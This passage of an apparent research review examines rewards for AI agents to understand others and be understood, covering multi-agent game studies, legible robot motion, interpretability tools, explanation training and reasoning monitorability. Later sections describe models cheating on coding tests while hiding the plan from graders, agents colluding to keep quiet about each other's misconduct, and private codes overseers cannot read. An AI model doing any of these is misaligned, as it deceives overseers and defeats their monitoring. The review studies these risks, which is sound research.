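In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper cooperated often at first, then less often, stayed at that level long enough to keep its partner cooperating, and finally exploited its partner almost completely. In Stag Hunt, the shaper led its partner to an outcome good for both. The partner learned the same way in both games, so its openness to influence did not determine whether it was helped or harmed.

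The shaper's reward had a large effect on cooperation. Garcia Segura and colleagues gave the shaper a bonus for mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and they liken this bonus to an intrinsic reward. With it, both players learned to cooperate and the partner's reward rose to 2.86. They also considered rewarding the shaper for the sum of both players' payoffs, but then the equilibrium was for the shaper to cooperate while its partner defected. Unlike the DeepMind reward, the successful bonus directly rewarded the desired outcome. The study used only one model, with 2 billion parameters, and the players could not talk to each other.

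Agents can come to cooperate when each is open to the other's influence. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 100-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple programs whose probability of cooperating depended only on the result of the previous round. The agents had to infer what kind of partner they had from the moves so far. They learned to cooperate with one another, although each was rewarded only for its own score.

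The researchers traced this result in stages:

1. An agent trained against the simple programs learned to work out its partner's strategy during a game and adapt to it.
2. A second agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learned to extort it. It used the first agent's tendency to adapt to push it into cooperating on unfair terms.
3. When two extortionists played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and further training strengthened this until both cooperated.

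In two control experiments, the agents learned to defect. In one, they trained only with another learner, not with the simple programs. In the other, the researchers told each agent at the start which program it faced, or that its partner was another learner. More information about the partner produced less cooperation, apparently because the agents no longer needed to infer anything during play. They did not learn to adapt to their partners, so neither could gain by pressuring the other to change.

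This is arguably the best available reason to think that impressionability can support cooperation without leaving agents permanently open to abuse. But it depends on both agents being able to resist. The frozen agent in the second stage understood its partner just as well, but its partner still exploited it. The agents were also small networks playing one game, so we don't yet know whether the same process works when partners have unequal power or can leave.

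### Language models that reason about their partners

Language models can already reason about other agents to some extent without any special reward, but the evidence on whether this helps them cooperate is mixed. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that language models cooperate readily but coordinate poorly, and that neither larger models nor standard methods for improving reasoning reliably help.

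*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for some of the poor coordination. In its simplest game, two agents choose A or B at the same time and score only if they choose differently. A level-0 agent doesn't think about its partner. A level-1 agent assumes its partner is at level 0, and a level-2 agent assumes its partner is at level 1.

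Suppose two agents score only when one chooses A and the other chooses B. If a level-0 agent chooses A, a level-1 agent predicts this and chooses B, so they score. Two level-1 agents each expect the other to choose A, so both choose B and get nothing. A level-2 agent expects its partner to choose B, so it chooses A, which works with a level-1 partner but not with a level-0 one.

| Levels of the two agents | Points in the choice game (maximum 75) | Steps to finish in *Overcooked* (limit 100) |
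|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 96 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 84 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 95–99 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 44 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 49–51 |

These points come from the version in which agents remember only the previous round. Mu and colleagues also built an agent that tracks which level best predicts its partner's moves and responds accordingly. They report that it coordinates well with different kinds of partner.

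The results raise a problem for giving every agent the same drive to understand others, because two agents that both adjust to each other can do worse than a pair in which only one adjusts. In the touch task, the agents solved a similar problem by taking turns. However, all the games that Mu and colleagues used are fully cooperative, so they test agents' ability to coordinate but not their willingness to do so.

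In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine language models would cooperate in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. All but the oldest defected almost every time. The researchers then told the models how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%. As the stated similarity rose, six models switched to cooperation, some gradually and some suddenly, and cooperated fully once it reached a level between 60% and 80%. One model still always defected, and another cooperated most at 80% but never above that.

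The models' reasons for cooperating were mostly selfish. If the other player thinks as a model does, the model's own choice is evidence of what the other player will choose. Kundu and colleagues represent this with a number b, the probability that the other player would make the same change of strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, two cooperating players get 1 each. A player considering defecting expects the other to defect too with probability b, for a payoff of 0, and otherwise to keep cooperating, for a payoff of 1.5. The expected payoff from defecting is therefore 1.5(1 − b), which is less than 1 if b is above one third. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because defecting does not cause the other player to defect.

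This kind of cooperation requires only a belief about the partner, even a false one. Three models cooperated after learning that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and two responded to random scores. When models read each other's answers and reasoning and judged similarity themselves, they cooperated more consistently, but they also tended to rate others as very similar to themselves. A partner that made itself look similar might therefore gain their cooperation and then defect.

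More knowledge of a partner's past can also make cooperation less likely. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 87% of Prisoner's Dilemma rounds when it had no record of earlier rounds, 99% when it could see the last round, and 25% when it could see the last 80. The effect depends on the model, since Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B cooperated essentially always at every record length. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models cooperate less in public goods games, in which each player can contribute to a shared fund or keep its money and still benefit from others' contributions.

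People may behave similarly. Dafoe and colleagues cite experiments in which people gave more to a shared fund when they had to decide quickly, perhaps because reflection made them consider not contributing. None of these studies rewarded language models for understanding others or being understood, so they test the ability to understand others rather than the drive to do so. But they suggest that such a drive would not make agents cooperative just by improving their models of each other.

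### Selective openness

If being understood can help or harm an agent, it seems sensible for the agent to be open with some partners and guarded with others. Expectation alignment does one form of this by rewarding agents for being predictable to teammates and unpredictable to opponents, but the agents must be told who is on which side. The DeepMind reward does not distinguish between teammates and opponents.

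An agent could also be selective about what it reveals. In the payment example, agent 1 benefits if agent 0 knows that it likes contact, because otherwise agent 0 may never offer any. But if agent 0 also knows that contact is worth exactly 0.1 per step to agent 1, it could ask for help that reduces agent 1's reward by 0.09, leaving agent 1 with almost no net gain. Dafoe and colleagues describe technical methods for this kind of partial disclosure, which they call structured transparency. For example, cryptography can let researchers analyse many people's medical records without seeing the records.

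The drawback is that others have to guess why an agent is withholding something, and silence looks more suspicious as openness becomes more common. Suppose Row, in the assurance game, might meet any of 100 partners, of whom 70 would choose C and 30 would choose D. If none of them reveals anything, Row is 70% confident that its partner will choose C. This is above the 52% it needs, so it chooses C. Now suppose that 50 of the 70 reveal their preference and the other 20 stay silent because they value their privacy. Only 20 of the 50 silent partners would choose C, so Row's confidence in a silent partner falls to 40% and it chooses D. The 20 cooperative partners who stayed silent then get 0.5 instead of 1.

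Full openness allows commitments that are otherwise impossible. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. A program can be written to cooperate only if the other will too, which makes cooperation stable even in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that the classical theory assumes each program sees all of the other. It also notes that this openness can help agents collude. For example, two AI agents that could each report the other's misconduct to their human overseers might cooperate by keeping quiet.

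In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write game-playing programs that could read each other's code. They first tested whether models could understand such code by asking which of 239 programs would always cooperate with a fully cooperative partner for ten rounds. With the program names hidden, the best model was right 88% of the time. An agent may therefore be misunderstood even when others can read its code.

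They then had agents write programs for ten successive matches, with access to their opponent's code from the previous match. They told some agents to maximise their score without deceiving or exploiting anyone, some to deceive when it helped, and some only to maximise their score. The other two kinds moderately exploited the honest agents. Only the deceptive agents made much use of feints, meaning code that seemed designed to mislead its reader, but they did not do substantially better than their opponents.

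In a simulation where the more successful kinds of agent became more common, a population playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma could remain entirely honest or entirely deceptive, but in a version of *Coins*, the agents that simply maximised their score took over. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that honest agents did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma because strategies like tit-for-tat are easy to write as programs.

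Tit-for-tat also suggests that an agent can protect itself by retaliating instead of keeping its strategy secret. Dafoe and colleagues note that others can understand tit-for-tat and that it answers defection with defection. Even a player who understands it perfectly can exploit it for only one round at a time. In the open-source games, the honest agents likewise relied heavily on countermeasures against their opponents' programs. An agent with a drive to be understood might be similarly safe if its partners could see that it would stop cooperating when they exploited it.

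## Effects on how well people can understand AI agents

People who work with an AI agent also need to understand it, but they can't train alongside it for thousands of episodes as a partner agent can. Robotics researchers faced this problem early, because someone clearing a table next to a robot has to know which cup the robot is about to pick up.

### Predictable and legible movement

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two easily confused properties. A *predictable* movement is the one an observer would expect if they already knew the robot's goal. A *legible* movement lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares the difference to that between people's usual scrawl in a diary and the more careful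 handwriting they use when someone else has to read it.

Both properties depend on a cost function C that the observer expects the robot to keep low, such as the length of its path. The predictability of a movement is exp(−C), so the movement with the lowest C is the most predictable.

To measure legibility, the robot estimates what an observer would infer from the first part of the movement. If the observer considers only the cheapest way to finish it, the probability of each possible goal G is

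P(G | movement so far) ∝ P(G) · exp( V_G(S) − V_G(Q) )

S is where the hand started, Q is where it is now, and V_G is the lowest cost of reaching G from a given position. P(G) is the probability, before the hand moves, that G is the goal. The exponent is therefore the hand's progress towards G.

Suppose one object is 20 cm straight ahead of the hand and another is 8 cm to the right of the first. The hand is reaching for the object on the right, the observer initially considers both objects equally likely to be the target, and each centimetre of movement adds a penalty of 1.

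| First 5 cm of the movement | Progress towards the left object | Progress towards the right object | Probability of the right object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the right object | 4.5 cm | 5.0 cm | 62% |
| Further out to the right | 2.5 cm | 4.1 cm | 82% |

Swinging out to the right makes the whole path about 0.9 cm longer, so its predictability falls to 40% of that of the straight path. In return, the observer can identify the goal sooner. To score a whole movement, a program averages the probability of the true goal G* over time. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the formula as

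legibility = ∫ P(G* | movement up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

where the weight f(t) is larger at the beginning, when the information is most useful.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested these ideas on 432 people recruited online. They watched videos in which a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reached for one of two objects close together. Some participants imagined the path they expected, then rated how well the video matched it on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, they rated the predictable paths 0.8 points higher than the legible ones. Others stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal. On a score that combined speed and accuracy, the legible paths averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, while guessing at random would have averaged 2.5. Both differences were statistically significant, but the type of path explained only about 2% of the variation in each measure.

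The predictability formula failed for HERB, as participants found the supposedly legible path at least as predictable as the direct one. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object, each described a different path. One thought its large hand would have to avoid the other object, and another thought it would move one joint at a time. A robot that uses the same cost function for everyone will therefore surprise some people.

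The researchers also found that a robot can exaggerate too much. They generated a series of paths for the dot, allowing each to stray further than the last from the expected path to raise its legibility score. Among 297 participants, actual legibility rose at first and then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. They were less confident about the goal when the exaggeration was extreme than when it was moderate, and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither object. The formula could not account for this confusion because it assumed that the observer was choosing between the two objects.

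*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites studies in which legible motion also increased people's trust, comfort and sense of safety. But a robot that can calculate the path most likely to reveal its goal can also calculate one that suggests a false goal. Dragan (2015) extends the method to deception in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*. Legibility also depends on the observer. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) plans movements for several observers at once, and notes that approaches differ in what information the observer has and how the observer draws inferences from it.

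### From goals to private states

Robots can also reveal what they believe. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) considers robots that share control with a person, such as an arm that the person partly steers. Such a robot has no goal of its own, so its movements show which goal it has inferred the person has, and the amount of control it takes shows how confident it is. The person can then correct a wrong guess before the arm reaches the wrong object.

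In their June 2025 essay on consciousness, Fernando and colleagues propose a much more general version. They suggest rewarding an agent for the mutual information between its private state and a public representation that people can decode, while preserving its performance on its task. One way to write this is

r = r(task) + β·I(Z;M)

where Z is the agent's private state, M is the message, diagram or other representation it produces, and β sets the weight of the reward.

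The requirement that people can decode M is essential, because mutual information does not guarantee it. For any particular observer,

I(Z;M) ≥ H(Z) + E[ log₂ q(z | m) ]

where q(z | m) is the probability that the observer gives to the agent's true state after seeing the message. The right-hand side measures how much the observer has learned. Suppose an agent has four equally likely states and uses a different symbol for each, so that H(Z) and I(Z;M) are both 2 bits.

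| Observer | Probability given to the true state | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the code | 1 | 2 bits |
| Does not know the code, so ignores the symbols | 0.25 | 0 bits |
| Misreads the code and is 97% sure of a wrong state | 0.01 | −4.6 bits |

The agent would get the same reward with all three observers. To reward it for being understood by people, a designer would have to replace I(Z;M) with the right-hand side and take q from people's answers or from a good model of how they interpret messages. If the agent took q from its model of itself instead, it would make the same mistake that expectation alignment can make with dissimilar neighbours, and miss misunderstandings that only the observer has.

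The designer also needs access to Z to check whether the observer was right. In a simulated game, Z might be a hidden number that the program supplied. For a language model, Z would have to be something researchers already know how to identify in the network or could infer from behaviour.

### What interpretability research contributes

Fernando and colleagues argue that interpretability research, which studies how trained networks work internally, has "empirically" shown that a drive to be understood can be a formal training objective. Some of the methods they cite support this, but others only help researchers interpret networks that were not trained to be understood.

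A concept bottleneck forces a network to express its reasons in human-chosen terms before it produces an answer. A driving network, for instance, might have to output whether the road is wet and whether a pedestrian is near, then choose its speed from those two outputs alone. A person could read the outputs, correct a wrong one and see how the speed changed. Because the bottleneck is in place during training, it also shapes what the network learns.

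But other information might still get through. If the network sometimes outputs 0.91 for "wet road" and sometimes 0.93, the difference could carry information about something else, such as the type of road. Researchers call this concept leakage. The belief layer of Oguntola and colleagues needed extra training to prevent a similar problem.

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, built a bottleneck into teams of agents that play foraging games and small StarCraft battles. Each agent summarises what it has observed and done as a small set of concepts, and estimates the value of its actions from those concepts alone. For each concept, the network computes a probability p that it is present and mixes two learned vectors:

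c = p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻

where c⁺ represents the concept's presence and c⁻ its absence. People do not choose these concepts in advance. To keep them connected to the game, training requires that a second network can reconstruct the agent's observation from them, and that the team's combined concepts can be used to reconstruct the state of the whole game. Researchers still have to work out afterwards what each concept stands for.

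Sun and colleagues also give their agents an intrinsic reward, but it is for novelty:

r_int = ‖ĉ(next) − c(next)‖²

where ĉ(next) is the prediction of the agents' next concepts and c(next) is what those concepts turn out to be. An agent earns more when its concepts change in ways that its model failed to predict, so this is a form of curiosity, and its weight shrinks as training goes on. The bottleneck makes the agents easier to inspect, but they get no reward when somebody understands them.

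Dictionary learning provides much weaker support. Researchers take a finished language model and train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. The pressure to be sparse applies to the dictionary and doesn't change the language model, so it doesn't make the model more understandable, although Fernando and colleagues describe the method as creating an intrinsic pressure on the model to be so.

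They also cite a method that measures how strongly a concept chosen by a person affects a network's prediction. They suggest that developers could turn this measure into a training objective. That may well be possible, but it is not evidence of what would happen if developers did so.

Even as tools for reading models, such methods may help less than the essay implies. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether three tools for reading a model's internal activity, one of them a sparse autoencoder, helped an observer predict how the model would behave. Their procedure, CHIVE, works in four steps:

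1. The target model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. A second model looks for unexpected behaviour in the answers.
3. An investigator agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how each edit changes the frequency of the behaviour.
4. An independent judge checks how well the results support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, which suggests that the names had misled the model.

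Karvonen and colleagues used such experiments to collect claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed it by at most 15. An observer, itself a strong language model, then judged each claim from the original conversation. In some trials it could also use the sparse autoencoder or one of the other two tools, which describe internal activity in words.

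None of the tools improved the observer's judgements. This held for both target models and for observers from three companies. The tools' output usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other. One tool's descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit did change the behaviour.

The same kinds of tools have helped when researchers trained a model to hide a secret, perhaps because the secret shows up as a concept that is out of place in the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues also did not let the observer intervene in the model's internal activity, because that would have come close to running the experiment the observer was supposed to predict. Their results therefore do not rule out that interpretability tools help people in other ways, but they suggest that making internal features visible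 is not enough to make behaviour understandable.

### Language models that keep track of their users

An agent motivated to make itself understood needs some idea of what people already know. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a language model should build a mental model of its user and use it to help the user understand the language model. For example, a language model that remembers that a user is unfamiliar with gravitational waves can explain them before using the concept in another explanation. This memory may exist only in the conversation, or the system could keep an explicit record of what the user understands and what confuses them.

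This comes closer than dictionary learning to combining a drive to understand with a drive to be understood. The model tries to understand the person so that the person can understand the model better. It should also do this without being asked, so that a user doesn't have to know which question to ask. By contrast, SAMI, the system that misread students' introductions, responded to a mistake only after a student complained.

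*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* defines a kind of behaviour rather than a reward. To train a model to behave this way, a developer would need to measure whether users' mental models had become more accurate. Users' own reports would be a poor measure, because people can think they understand something when they do not.

### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

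A stricter test, called counterfactual simulatability, is whether someone who has read a model's explanation can predict what the model will do with a different input. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example in which a user asks whether dolphins swim. The model answers yes and explains that all aquatic animals swim. The user would then expect it to say that starfish swim. If the model says they don't, its explanation has misled the user, even though both of its answers were correct.

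An observer might predict a model's answer correctly without an explanation, so *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares predictions made before and after the observer sees one. The observer first predicts the model's answer to a new question after seeing the original question and the model's answer to it, then predicts again after also seeing the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) makes a similar comparison with both people and language models as observers.

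Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, turned this kind of test into a training reward. They ask a model to explain how it handles a certain type of request, and separately give it a request of that type. The model does not see its explanation when it responds, or its response when it explains. A scoring function φ then measures how well the explanation fits the response, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The researchers minimise

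L = λ·L(behaviour) + (1 − λ)·L(explanation)

where each L falls as φ rises. With λ = 0, training changes only the explanations, so that they describe the model's existing behaviour more accurately. With λ = 1, it changes only the behaviour, so that the model does what its explanations say. The second option is a form of rewarding predictability, with a written rule in place of the neighbours' expectations.

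They first tried this on 100 imaginary coins, each with its own name and probability of landing heads. They trained the model to produce realistic sequences of flips for every coin, but taught it to state the probability for only 50. For another 40, they rewarded it for stating a probability that fitted the sequences it produced. They kept the last ten for testing.

The reward is the logarithm of the probability that a coin with the stated bias would produce the model's own sequence. For a sequence of ten flips with seven heads, it is

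| Stated probability of heads | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −6.93 |
| 0.7 | −6.11 |
| 0.9 | −7.65 |

The model does best by stating how often it actually produces heads. Before this training, its stated probabilities for the 40 coins fitted its behaviour worse than a constant guess would have, with an R² of −0.23 (1 would be a perfect match). Afterwards, R² was 0.65. On the ten test coins, R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64, about the same as for a model that had been given the true probabilities of the other 90 coins. The model had apparently learned something general about reporting its own tendencies.

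In the second experiment, the model wrote rules for when it would refuse a request. No exact calculation can show whether a response follows a rule written in English, so a jury of language models scored φ, with each juror using a different ethical theory. A precise rule should lead all the jurors to the same verdict despite their different theories.

To find out whether the rules helped an outsider, Pres and colleagues asked a different company's model to predict the responses to 400 borderline requests, with and without the rules. They calculated

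gain = (accuracy with rule − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if the rule raises accuracy from 60% to 92%, the gain is 0.32/0.40, or 0.8. A negative gain means the rule made predictions worse. The researchers also measured how often harmful requests from a standard safety test succeeded.

| Training | Gain from the model's rules | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
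| None | −0.09 | 15% |
| Behaviour only | −0.29 | 0.5% |
| Both equally | 0.66 | 3.5% |

Training only the explanations gave the largest gain, 0.81, but made the model less safe than the other two methods did. In another test, the outside model wrote new requests that it expected the trained model to refuse based on its rules. The original model refused 36% of such requests, and the model with trained explanations refused 92%. The latter also answered 99% of the requests its rules implied it should answer.

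After behaviour training, the rules helped the outside model even less on the 400 borderline requests. In the test with newly written requests, however, the trained model refused 62% of those that its rules implied it should refuse, up from 36%. Behaviour training also raised its refusal rate on harmless requests from 1% to 10%. The abstract says that such refusals did not increase substantially, which seems to understate the change.

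### Explanations that persuade without being accurate

The main objection to rewarding an agent for being understood is that it may learn to make people feel that they understand it when they don't. Suppose a model refuses half of the requests of some type, and an observer starts out 50% sure that it will refuse the next one. A confident explanation then convinces the observer that the model refuses 95% of them. If the model earns reward for the observer's confidence, the explanation raises its reward. If its reward is the average logarithm of the probability the observer gave to what actually happens, as with the coins, the explanation lowers it from −1 bit to about −2.2 bits.

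Karvonen and colleagues found signs of this problem when they trained models on explanations written by CHIVE's investigator. The trained models' explanations helped weak observers predict the models' behaviour but misled strong observers, because the explanations made specific, confident claims that were often false. Weak observers may have benefited from any guidance at all, while strong observers already had good judgement that the false claims could override. The models learned by imitation, without any reward for persuasion, so the finding shows that a model can pick up the style of a good explanation without its accuracy, but not how much worse a reward for persuasion would make the problem.

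Models can also learn to explain themselves in a narrow test without learning to do so more generally. In many studies, researchers plant a hint in a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and reward the model for admitting that the hint changed its answer. Karvonen and colleagues report that one such method, by Hase and Potts, improved results by 35 percentage points in tests with planted hints, but by only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions.

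A model can also satisfy the reward by being vague. Pres and colleagues found that, without safeguards, their models often ended up saying that they follow the principle "be safe" in every situation. Almost any response fits this rule under some interpretation, so it doesn't help anyone predict when a model will refuse. This is similar to an agent standing still to make its movements predictable. A model that said it would refuse everything, and did, would also be consistent but useless.

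Each of their remedies removes one easy way to get reward. The prompt requires the model to state what it will and will not produce, and under which conditions. The jurors with conflicting ethical views penalise rules that depend on interpretation. An extra reward discourages refusals that the stated rule does not call for, and another term limits how far the model's behaviour can drift when only its explanations are supposed to change. The training requests also have to include some that the rule allows and some that it does not. Qwen3-8B, a second model, refused so rarely that its rules about refusing were hardly ever tested, so a vague rule could score as well as a precise one.

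The most general remedy is to check explanations on new cases with an observer who had no part in training, because a model can adapt to the particular judge that rewards it. Pres and colleagues suggest this as one reason why behaviour training did better at satisfying their own judges, which were copies of the model, than at matching the outside model's expectations. For CHIVE's final labels, a program edits the prompt, runs the model again and counts what happens, so the labels do not rely on a judge's opinion of an explanation. An investigation costs about $1 to $2, so developers could afford thousands.

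This check requires rerunning the model under the right conditions, and anyone who can do that has less need of an explanation, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge. Explanations matter most for questions that no simple edit to the prompt can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. Testing explanations on easier questions still gives some indication of how far to trust them on harder ones.

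It is also unclear whether a model trained in this way reveals anything private. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The self-predictions therefore seem to have come from general patterns in the model's behaviour, which an outsider could learn from the same data. A reward for exposing an agent's private state would have to make the agent reveal more than these patterns.

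### Reasoning that people can monitor

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people another way to understand them. *Monitorability* is the extent to which an overseer can detect what a model is doing by reading that reasoning. OpenAI (2026) says in *Safety overview: GPT‑6 Astra* that the monitorability of its model's reasoning fell.

A developer might try to reverse such a fall by rewarding clear reasoning, but *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, 2026) describes hiding a model's reasoning from the automated graders that score it during training. The usual argument for this is that a grader that reads the reasoning also changes it. Suppose a model plans to cheat on a programming task by writing code that recognises the tests, and states this plan in its reasoning. If the grader penalises the plan, the model can avoid the penalty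 either by not cheating or by cheating without stating the plan. In the second case, the reasoning looks better but the overseer learns less from it.

Rewarding legible reasoning carries the same risk, because a grader has to read the reasoning to reward it. If graders see and reward only the final answer, a model has no incentive to deceive readers of its reasoning, but it also has no incentive to help them. Its reasoning could then drift into shorthand that works for the model but confuses everyone else.

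One compromise would be to leave the reasoning unrewarded and reward a separate explanation for how well it predicts behaviour, as Pres and colleagues do. The reasoning could then provide independent evidence for checking the explanation. The separation would be imperfect because the same network produces both, and training it to explain itself in a certain style might affect how it reasons. Unrewarded reasoning can also be misleading. When Karvonen and colleagues ran CHIVE on models that reason before answering, they found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict from the visible reasoning, and some cases where the reasoning misrepresented the cause.

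### Codes that only agents can read

Two agents can understand each other perfectly and still be opaque to people. The mathematics of the rewards in earlier sections allows for this, because mutual information does not depend on which signal stands for which state. If f is any rule that swaps the signals one for one, then

I(f(X);Y) = I(X;Y)

In the signalling game with three states and three signals, six codes worked equally well. With ten of each, there are 10!, or 3,628,800. People might find a few of these natural, such as one where higher tones stand for larger numbers, but two agents that earn reward only from each other have no reason to prefer those codes.

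In the touch task, too, each pair of agents could settle on its own rule, and a person who joined them would have to discover it. That might be easy with so few events, but more complex agents could develop codes with far more signals, whose meanings depend on what happened earlier.

People can sometimes work out such a code from its context. Jaques and colleagues could interpret their *Cleanup* agent's walking because they could see both the agent and the apples. This would have been harder if its movements had referred to something inside the agent, such as its confidence in a plan. The agents also don't have to make their code worth decoding for an outsider, and if they were colluding against their overseers, they would do better with a code that nobody else could read.

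In their essay, Fernando and colleagues cite two ways to make agents' messages easier to decode. In one, researchers tie the messages to a numerical map of word meanings taken from human language. In the other, agents produce a sparse code of symbols that a partner network can reconstruct. Only the first helps people much, because a partner can easily decode a sparse code whose symbols mean nothing to a person. People might misunderstand even ordinary words, since two agents rewarded only for coordinating could come to use "blue" to mean "wait" and still understand each other as well as before.

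Dragan and Srinivasa's robot avoids private codes because its legibility score is based on how people already expect an efficient movement to look. The reward that Strouse and colleagues gave Alice for revealing her goal is calculated for an observer who knows her policy. Apart from any harm to her performance on the task, she would get just as much of this reward by always stepping left first when her goal was on the right as by stepping right. Her observer, Bob, could learn that rule by watching her, but a person seeing her for the first time would be misled.

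Training agents with people would tie their codes to human expectations, but it would take a lot of time. The DeepMind agents trained for about 2,000 episodes. If a person spent one minute judging each episode, one training run would take about 33 hours, and the experiment used five runs per setting. Designers are therefore likely to use a model of human observers for most of the training. An agent could then learn a code that only the model can decode, so designers would still need to test the agent regularly with people who had never encountered it.
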